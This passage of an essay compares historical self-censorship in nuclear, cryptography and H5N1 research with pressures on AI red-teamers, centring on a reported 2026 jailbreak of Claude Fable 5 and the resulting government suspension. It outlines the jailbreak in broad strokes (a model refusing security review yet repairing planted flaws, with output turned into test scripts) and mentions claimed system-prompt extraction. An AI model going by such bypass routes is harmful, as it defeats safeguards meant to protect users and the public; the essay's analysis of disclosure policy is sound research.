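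This may be the most valuable omission in any of the three cases. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it, and depended instead on a rare form of hydrogen they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Szilard also got Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. Szilard told him that his own paper was secret, implying an official effort that did not yet exist. Turner may therefore have delayed publication because he thought the government wanted him to, although it had not asked.

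In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a review committee under the National Research Council. Journal editors sent it papers they were unsure about, and Breit circulated them among the members and told the editors the committee's decision. The government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and still nominally in effect in June 1945. According to *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, karvind's short summary of a physics magazine's article, *Physical Review* did not publish the discovery of plutonium until several months after the bombing of Nagasaki.

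The Smyth Report praises American scientists for their "complete cooperation". That is generous given Fermi's anger, but most of them do seem to have shared the aim by the summer of 1940. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt that the country was practically at war. He cooperated as a precaution. Fermi's silence is harder to classify because he thought the carbon result should be public, but nothing in Weart's account suggests he feared punishment. He had said he would accept a majority decision, and he did.

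Secrecy hurt some people more than others. Szilard told the uranium committee that a physicist without a reputation should be compensated for giving up publication, and suggested a special fund to pay such people extra. Breit offered a less expensive form of compensation. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

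### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium that included papers on powerful new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, wrote to warn that presenting the papers could expose the authors and the IEEE to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

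*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to a National Academies study, describes the episode. The NSA's director, Admiral Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. That may well be true, but when the letter reached the IEEE, a reader who discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA couldn't tell whether he was speaking for the agency.

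The symposium went ahead and the government took no action. But because of the letter, faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers, so that the universities would provide legal backing.

Officials also issued binding orders in these years, but these were less successful than one might expect. In 1978 the Patent Office told George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, that he could face two years in prison for disclosing the principles of an encryption device he had invented. The order gave no justification or end date. After public protests, the government withdrew it within about two months. The government also lifted a similar order against three engineers in Seattle who had invented a voice scrambler. Opponents of a secrecy order have a document they can show reporters, which opponents of informal pressure may not.

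Funding gave the government a quieter way to apply pressure. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much academic research, agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals in cryptography. The NSF kept the final decision and said it would disregard unexplained objections. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote that two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would probably produce results that would seriously harm national security if published. He suggested that both men talk to the NSA about funding their work instead.

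The NSF funded both, with conditions. Adleman's award required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rivest's employer, objected to that wording and negotiated a different version. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter. Wallerstein doesn't describe any effect on Rivest's research, but a scientist without such a prominent employer might have changed the proposal in response to the pressure.

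In 1980 the American Council on Education formed a study group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because none of them had sought a security clearance, so they couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. They recommended a trial in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could still ignore the panel's conclusion.

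By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through this process. The NSA thought that two had implications for national security, and Wallerstein says all parties were satisfied with how they resolved those cases. He doesn't say whether the authors changed the papers, delayed them, or persuaded the NSA to drop its objections. He also doesn't say how many authors declined to take part or removed something before sending a manuscript. So we can't tell how many papers the scheme changed, though its visible effect was small.

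The scientists never fully agreed on the aim. The study group accepted the need for restrictions only as a working hypothesis, and Davida, a member, refused to sign. He warned that voluntary review could lead to compulsory review, and that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems. Secrecy also weakened security, because American businesses needed good encryption to protect their data. The NSA, by contrast, was unhappy that a "blockbuster" paper might still reach a journal's readers before the agency had understood it.

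Wallerstein doubted that the model would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, and an agency with the expertise to read them.

### The two influenza papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had similar results. The US government had funded both projects, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

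Fouchier's description of the virus did little to calm people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the journals' editors were the first to request a security review. They asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on dual-use biology. In December the board voted unanimously that the papers should be published only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of someone misusing the methods.

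The board could only advise, but the US health department agreed with it, and the department's research agency had paid for the work, so the request was also coming from the authors' funder. The request was new mainly because a government body made it. *Physical Review* had held back submitted papers in 1940, first at their authors' request and then at the request of Breit's committee, though *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the H5N1 request unprecedented in scientific research.

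In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, 40 researchers backed it. The pause lasted about a year, longer than the dispute over the papers. Some of the researchers probably thought the work needed better safeguards, and some may have hoped to head off regulation.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised manuscripts with more information about how easily the viruses spread, and the board reversed its decision. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that the board's members had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed.

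The board had also found no good international way to pass the details to people who needed them, and no agency willing to do the job, according to Ken Berns, one of its members. IBBIS later took on that job for Wittmann and colleagues' protein data, but in 2012 the choice was closer to publishing everything or withholding the details from public health laboratories that were watching for dangerous mutations in birds.

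*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's that June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised version abroad, under European rules meant to stop the spread of weapons technology. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His institution went to court over whether a scientific manuscript needed one, and a Dutch court sided with the government in 2013.

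The licence was a legal requirement, so it doesn't count as informal pressure. It limited Fouchier's choices more than the American board could, and his employer could challenge it in court.

### What researchers say they did after political criticism

Histories like these include only the disputes that somebody wrote down, so a scientist who quietly changed subject in 1978 would not appear in them. The best direct evidence about such people comes from the sociologist Joanna Kempner. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Kempner, Perlis and Merz interviewed researchers about the limits on what they study. They found, for example, that animal rights activists had deterred some of them from using certain animals.

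Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied an episode in which politicians criticised research without stopping it. In July 2003 Congressman Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. He lost by two votes. That October, members of Congress questioned the NIH's director about ten grants, and a staff member then mistakenly sent him a much longer list of 157 researchers, most of whom studied sex, drug use and related behaviour. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and cancelled none.

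Two to three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers (a 64% response rate). She then sent a survey to all 162 people whose grants the critics had named, and 82 (51%) replied.

| What the researchers reported | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed potentially controversial words from grant titles and abstracts | 51% |
| Reframed studies to make them less politically sensitive | 7% |
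| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Agreed or strongly agreed that the controversy had a chilling effect | 71% |

Four people also changed jobs or moved abroad, and one of them said the controversy had ended their research career.

Kempner's abstract says that a quarter of the researchers eliminated entire topics, but her detailed results show that this quarter includes the 7% who only reframed their work. Most commonly, researchers just deleted words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange", sometimes on the advice of NIH staff, and carried on much as before. One said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Readers of the grant database learn less from a title like that, though the findings may still appear in full. A few researchers thought that the suggested changes sometimes amounted to a different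 project.

Half the people Kempner surveyed didn't answer, and they might differ from those who did. Three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to talk. About 14 respondents said they had dropped or not renewed a study. The true share of the 162 people surveyed was therefore between about 9%, if no non-respondents had done the same, and about 58%, if all of them had. For removing words, the range is about 26% to 75%. These ranges assume that respondents remembered accurately and gave the right reason, and Kempner warns that they may not have. She had no comparison group, and says the study can't prove that the controversy caused the changes.

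Criticism also made some people more determined. About 10% felt pride at being on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Even those who felt pride reported some self-censorship.

The researchers Kempner studied worked on politically controversial subjects. Their critics complained that the work wasted public money or offended them, and none raised the risk that terrorists or hostile states would misuse the results. A researcher who dropped a study therefore probably didn't do so because she thought its findings were dangerous. A dual-use researcher might well have that reason, so a survey would have to ask her about both the fear of criticism and the danger of the findings.

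Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of life scientists who do dual-use work. Later research on self-censorship mostly concerns pressure from colleagues over controversial claims. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reviews surveys in which 4–11% of US faculty said they had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over teaching or research. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* surveyed 470 professors in 2021 and found that those most confident that a taboo conclusion was true also reported the most self-censorship. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones and as much fear of consequences, including losing their jobs.

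## Has government action changed what AI red-teamers publish?

Some of the researchers Kempner surveyed removed words from their grant titles because of criticism from politicians, although nobody had cancelled a grant. In June 2026 the US government reacted much more forcefully to an AI red-teaming report that described a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, but it acted against the developer rather than the researchers. About a day after Amazon raised the report with senior officials, the model was unavailable to all customers worldwide.

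### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic staff tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

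Researchers at Amazon then found a way past one of the restrictions. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. It reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to sources cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon has not explained why it went to the government. A spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

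Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using two of its models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The directive was legally binding, unlike the letters and telephone calls of earlier decades. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress understood it to be an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The members cite a rule on military intelligence users abroad. Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised the fear in his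 letter that such users in Russia or China could get hold of the models.

The four members asked whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the order. Developers and red-teamers need these answers to predict which findings could put a model at risk.

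On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

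### Two accounts of what happened

David Sacks, a presidential technology adviser, gave the administration's side on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had bypassed the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once the company patched the jailbreak.

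Anthropic and people close to it dispute much of this. The table draws on Sacks's post, Anthropic's public statements and what unnamed people told Axios, Fortune (2026) and the news site Semafor, whose report Tom's Hardware describes.

| Disputed point | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Was the launch acceptable? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and failed to honour a recent executive order | The government had notice of the launch and explicitly approved it |
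| Did officials warn the company? | They spent hours early on Friday trying to get it to pull the model | It had no sign of their concern before an ultimatum with a 90-minute deadline |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei would neither fix the jailbreak nor withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| What did the jailbreak expose? | Parts of Mythos's dangerous abilities | Routine defensive work that other models could also do |
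| Did suspected Chinese access to Mythos matter? | It was part of the reason | The White House did not mention it when discussing the jailbreak |

Some of these accounts may describe the same conversation. If Anthropic spent Friday arguing that the jailbreak was trivial, an official could reasonably have taken that as a refusal while the company thought it was still discussing the evidence. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But if Anthropic had only 90 minutes, as its timeline indicates, it could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard, so its only real choice was to withdraw the model.

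The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The White House said officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked that access without any such threat. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. If he was wrong, a similar report about another company's model might not have led to a ban, and researchers who test other companies' models have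 less to fear.

### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic's main defence was that attackers would have gained nothing, because weaker models could do the same. It found that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could match Fable 5 on Amazon's test, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic also gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the critic of bounty NDAs quoted earlier, who runs Luta Security. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but would repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts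 that tested the repairs. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

Her conclusion is a little too strong. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. Fable 5 had also refused one version of the request and accepted another, which suggests a gap in its safeguards even if nothing dangerous resulted. Anthropic calls the behaviour a borderline case. It had deliberately set the safeguards to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it says the jailbreak worked only on requests of this kind.

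Moussouris also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Within about two weeks Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, so she was wrong that the company couldn't block it. But she was right that a fix would make the model worse, since Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

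Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks openly in future. They argued that any regulation should rest on scientific evaluations, go through a democratic rule-making process and give companies time to fix problems. They also said research like Amazon's is meant "to enable continuous improvement, not to ban the technology".

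The signatories relied on other people's descriptions of the report, since Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read it. In mid-June the public could hear from Anthropic, which had a product to defend, from a reviewer Anthropic had chosen, and from officials defending their order. Publishing the report, without the exploit demonstration if necessary, would have let independent experts settle much of the argument. Anthropic itself said the capability was already widely available, so publication would have added little risk.

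UK AISI had publicly reported a more serious jailbreak six weeks earlier, in its 30 April evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The evaluation, quoted in Evidence Trail's *The Fix Was In*, said that six hours of expert work had produced a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. No comparable order followed. The administration's answer seems to be that GPT-5.5 was less capable. An official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That would justify more concern about a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's special abilities, but Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's jailbreak did not unlock them.

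### What researchers could learn from the order

After the directive, researchers knew that a reported jailbreak could make a model unavailable to all its users. But the government sent them no order or warning and didn't forbid anyone to test a model or publish a jailbreak, so the directive was not informal state pressure on red-teamers in the way that Meyer's letter was on cryptographers.

The possibility that a report will lead to a model's suspension may worry public-spirited researchers most. As an invented example, suppose a red-teamer sees a 1% chance that her report will lead to a 19-day suspension of a model with 200 million users. The expected loss is 38 million days of use (0.01 × 19 × 200 million). Most people could switch to another model, so the real harm would be much smaller, and reporting a serious jailbreak might well be justified. Still, she has a reason to hesitate even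 if nobody would sue her or close her account.

A finding could still lead to a ban even if the researcher doesn't publish it. Officials acted on a report that Amazon had shared privately, and Anthropic has since promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. A researcher who wants to avoid causing a ban might therefore tell nobody, not even the developer. If fear of bans discourages private reports as well as papers, developers will leave more jailbreaks unfixed, and the order could make models less safe.

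The order also affected testing directly, because nobody outside could check Amazon's result on Fable 5 while Anthropic had Fable 5 switched off. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, foreign researchers would have lost access while Americans kept theirs. Moussouris compares this with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software" in language so broad that it covered vulnerability disclosure. She served on the US expert group that spent years winning exemptions for defensive work.

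Officials' treatment of Moussouris was closer to informal pressure. According to Axios, the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and saw Anthropic's decision to consult her as a provocation. She helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, whose order she was criticising. An expert with less standing, or with government contracts to lose, might decline to review the next disputed jailbreak. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) asks whether the government is creating "unwritten rules for AI security research". A rule about which experts a company may consult would be one of the hardest to prove.

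Developers also felt pressure. A person familiar with the matter called the order a "de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would avoid crossing the White House. According to DW, officials also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at first. Such pressure gives companies more reason to fix jailbreaks quickly, but also to keep outside testers under contracts that stop them from going to officials or the press.

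So far the clearest change in the rules has made publication easier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's NDA-free cyber reporting programme to the pressure that followed the suspension. They note that the company's biological programme kept its strict terms, although the risk there is no smaller. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock, which researchers whose reports used to go unanswered may welcome.

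### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

The best evidence that the suspension deterred anyone comes from one pseudonymous jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator. On 24 July he said he had a universal jailbreak but was withholding it, citing the political climate and his fear that the government would ban more models.

Pliny had been more open in June. Shortly after the launch of Fable 5, he announced he had got past its safeguards, and he later published what he said were the model's internal instructions. Anthropic replied that his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, and it did not confirm that the instructions were genuine, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). CyberScoop reports that claims by Amazon and one other researcher, whom it doesn't name, had alarmed officials before the order.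 If that researcher was Pliny, he had unusually good reason to think his posts could help get a model banned.

The same person publicised one jailbreak before the suspension and withheld another after it, for a reason connected with the suspension. A chilling effect would produce this pattern, but the July claim is unverified, and nobody can check it while the jailbreak is withheld. A disputed jailbreak in June and a universal one in July would also be very different findings, and a careful person might share the first and withhold the second under any government.

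He could also have had other reasons. Announcing a universal jailbreak brings attention whether or not the jailbreak exists, and keeping it private stops the developer from patching it. Mentioning politics makes the decision to withhold it sound principled. He may still have been sincere about his fear.

His stated reason is also hard to classify. He said he feared that other people would lose access to a model, so in one sense he was trying to prevent harm, as a cautious researcher does. But that harm would come from officials reacting to the jailbreak, whereas precautions are usually meant to prevent misuse. If the government credibly promised not to ban models over such findings, he would lose this reason for silence, even though the jailbreak would be just as dangerous. His silence is therefore closer to self-censorship, provided he thought the finding should otherwise be public.

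### Researchers who carried on

Others continued to publicise jailbreaks. While Fable 5 was offline, 0DIN, which sells AI security products, announced that 11 jailbreaks already in its catalogue had worked on the model within hours of its release. It called this number a minimum and expected its community of tens of thousands of researchers to find more once the model came back. 0DIN came close to saying openly that the order hadn't deterred it. But it profits when customers worry about jailbreaks, and the count doesn't show how serious they were. Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak could still be true if all 11 were narrow.

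FAR.AI included Fable 5 in its published July test, although the model had returned only that month. OpenAI disclosed in the system card it released with GPT-5.6 on 9 July that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in the model, often within hours. Either organisation could have cited the political climate as a reason to wait. OpenAI took a particular risk because officials had just asked it to restrict the same model.

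In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that many jailbreakers still post their findings on X rather than accept an NDA. They gave no count, so their remark can't show whether the number who do so fell after June.

These examples make it unlikely that red-teamers in general have stopped publishing, but they are weaker evidence about people who are easier to frighten. UK AISI is part of a foreign government, 0DIN gets publicity from its findings, and FAR.AI limits how much of its income comes from developers. A graduate student on a US visa has none of these protections, and nobody would have reported it if she had dropped a project in June.

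### The NIST study that never came out

A US agency had already withheld a red-teaming study before Fable 5 existed. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped run an exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where outside researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems. Wired reported in August 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. The exercise also showed where NIST's guidance on AI risk was hard to apply.

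NIST wrote up the results but didn't publish them. People familiar with the matter told Wired that the study was one of several AI documents the agency held back around the change of administration in January 2025, because it feared a clash with the incoming officials. If their account is right, NIST censored itself, since it acted before anyone had objected. But the sources were anonymous, and one said that publishing had already become difficult under President Biden, so ordinary delay may partly explain why the study wasn't published.

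The decision looks odder in light of the new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for the government to organise the same kind of exercise, in which outside researchers test AI systems for weaknesses. The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its risk guidance. Staff may have guessed correctly that the administration would dislike some of the study's language, but wrongly that it would dislike the subject.

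Unlike Pliny, the red-teamers who spent two days on the study's testing didn't decide to withhold the results. That decision was made inside an agency they didn't work for. NIST also had less reason for caution than someone with a working universal jailbreak, because it could have reported the types of failure without publishing the prompts.

### A voluntary clearinghouse and a compulsory one

On 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI, which officials later accused Anthropic of failing to honour. Section 2(d) establishes a clearinghouse in which several government agencies deal with cybersecurity vulnerabilities together. When it announced the end of the export controls, Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse. Its promise doesn't bind outside researchers, who can still decide what to publish.

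The clearinghouse's effect on red-teamers will depend partly on what counts as a vulnerability. The flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's test code clearly do. The jailbreak that made the model look for them is a different kind of weakness, and a researcher who reports one to Anthropic would want to know whether the report will also go to the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse also belongs to a government, so it wouldn't be the independent body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. That government has used a jailbreak report to suspend a model, and its intelligence agencies have their own uses for unpatched flaws.

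Chinese rules that took effect on 1 September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must first consult the vendor and report to the authorities. They may not publish tools for exploiting a flaw, or give details of an undisclosed one to any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

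These rules partly resemble ordinary coordinated disclosure, but unlike CERT/CC's policy, they set no date after which a researcher may publish an unfixed flaw. The state also learns of the flaw within days, possibly long before users are safe, and could use it for espionage in the meantime. The limits on sharing information abroad would prevent a Chinese researcher from sending an undisclosed flaw to a foreign clearinghouse.

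These rules were written for conventional software and hardware, and it isn't obvious that a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a network product. If it does, a Chinese researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models could tell each company, including foreign ones, but not an independent foreign group such as FAR.AI.

Researchers can at least learn most of what they may not do from written rules, whereas an American red-teamer has to guess which findings might lead to another order like the one against Fable 5. But the Chinese rules also forbid deliberately exaggerating a flaw's danger. A researcher who expects a dispute over severity, like the one between Anthropic and Sacks, could find that ban as intimidating as an unwritten rule.

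The authorities soon enforced the reporting duty. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered Log4Shell, the logging flaw that Anthropic later used to illustrate its severity scale. In line with coordinated disclosure, he reported it to the foundation that maintains the software. Chinese media reported that December that the ministry had suspended the company from a cybersecurity partnership for six months because it hadn't told the ministry promptly.

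## Is self-censorship in AI research of the same kind, and how could it be measured?

Alibaba Cloud's punishment is the kind of event that might make other researchers more cautious than the rules require. The claim that AI red-teamers censor themselves, as some cryptographers and pathogen researchers may have done, rests on the same expectation. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Vague rules with uncertain penalties make people withhold more than the rules require.
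2. AI red-teamers face such rules.
3. So AI red-teamers withhold findings that should be public.

The third step could be false even if the first two are true. Red-teamers might be unusually stubborn, or they might withhold only trivial findings or only those too dangerous to publish anyway.

### Do vague rules make people withhold too much?

The best recent evidence comes from economics. In early 2025, news organisations reported that US agencies were screening research grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". The published list was unofficial and perhaps incomplete, and using a listed word didn't automatically mean losing a grant. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines whether authors avoided the words anyway, using 28,081 economics working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026.

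They compared economists at US universities that rely heavily on federal research money with those at universities that rely on it less. After the list appeared, papers from the first group became 2.5 percentage points less likely, relative to the second, to use a listed word when discussing gender, race or the environment. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned one of these subjects, so some authors were probably changing topics as well as wording. In Kempner's survey, by contrast, the most common reaction was to delete words. The decline also appeared in papers that didn't acknowledge federal funding, which suggests that cancelled grants don't fully explain it.

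When Rohner and colleagues classify each author by her own university instead of by where her whole team works, the estimate falls to 1.2 points and is not statistically significant. The list also coincided with executive orders and real cancellations, so the economists were reacting to more than a vague list. Isolating the effect of vagueness would require a second group facing an equally severe but clear rule, and there wasn't one.

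China offers some evidence on the other side. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the country's new disclosure rules seemed likely at the end of 2021 to have a chilling effect on Chinese vulnerability research. The rules were unclear in places about whether they covered companies or individuals. Stewart Scott and his team used the patch reports of five large technology firms, including Apple and Microsoft, to tally the companies whose researchers were credited with finding flaws. They found very little change, according to SC Media's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China's vulnerability law*.

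Chinese researchers could still lawfully report a flaw in a foreign product to its maker. If the rules had scared them away from things that were still allowed, we would expect fewer of these reports. But the credits cover only flaws that somebody reported, so they can't show whether researchers withheld the worst ones.

Vagueness can also lead people to publish too much. Longpre and colleagues observe that researchers without explicit guidance may share their results too broadly or too narrowly. Which mistake they make probably depends on the penalties, since fear of losing an account discourages publication, while a conference's open-science rules encourage it. The first step of the argument is therefore plausible where the penalties fall mainly on publication, but not in general.

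### Do AI red-teamers face vague rules?

People who test hosted models often face unclear rules. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often claim in their documents to support independent research without stating when red-teaming would break the usage policy. Testers' colleagues also had very different ideas about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release prompts at all.

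Researchers who look for ordinary software flaws have similar trouble. Even where terms of service set limits on access, "it may not be certain how much legal weight those limits carry", according to a study quoted in Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*.

Vague rules can explain silence in only part of the field, mainly among people who test hosted models without any agreement, on subjects that no reporting programme covers. Other AI red-teamers know exactly what they may not do. OpenAI's bounty agreement, for example, is strict, but those who sign it know whether it covers their prompts. Vague rules also matter less to people who test downloaded models, because they have no account to lose.

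### How the pressure compares with earlier cases

| | Nuclear fission, 1939–40 | Cryptography, 1977–82 | H5N1 influenza, 2011–12 | AI red-teaming, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the pressure? | Other physicists, then a voluntary committee | A National Security Agency employee, then the agency | A US advisory board and the department that funded the work | Mainly developers, and since June 2026 perhaps the government |
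| What penalty do researchers fear? | Little beyond colleagues' disapproval | Prosecution or a lost grant | Lost funding or tighter regulation | A closed account, a lawsuit, lost contracts, or a ban on the model |
| How vague is the limit? | Fairly clear, since requests concerned particular results | Very vague in 1977, clearer once the review trial began | Clear, since the board named the details to remove | Vague in many terms of service, clear in most confidentiality agreements |
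| Does the researcher share the aim? | Most did by mid-1940 | Divided | Divided | Usually yes for preventing misuse, no for protecting a company's image |
| Do other outlets exist? | Few, once journals cooperated | Yes, and authors could ignore the reviewers | Few, while both journals waited | Many, including preprints and social media |

The entries for penalties in the fission and influenza cases are partly guesses, because the histories contain more about what people were asked to do than about what they feared.

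The biggest difference is that an AI developer controls access to its hosted model and is also the subject of the research. A cryptographer in 1978 didn't need the National Security Agency's permission to do mathematics, but a red-teamer can test a hosted model only while its developer lets her. Under a bounty agreement or an evaluation contract, the developer may also review her report. In the influenza case, the researchers' funder also asked for changes, but the papers weren't about the funder. An AI developer has a motive to dislike a red-teamer's conclusion and can easily punish her by withdrawing access.

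Felten's dispute with the recording industry is a closer precedent than any of the three in the table, because his results embarrassed the industry that tried to stop the paper. But Felten didn't need the industry's cooperation for his next project, whereas a red-teamer usually needs access to the same company's models again.

Dependence on companies can deter researchers even when nobody has threatened them. To study whether companies deter security research, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues had researchers ask 75 companies in writing for permission to test their products (*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*). Most of the companies either wouldn't discuss permission or attached significant restrictions. Before the requests went out, three researchers who had agreed to help send them withdrew. Two of them feared retribution because they or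 their staff often dealt with manufacturers and some of their projects had company funding.

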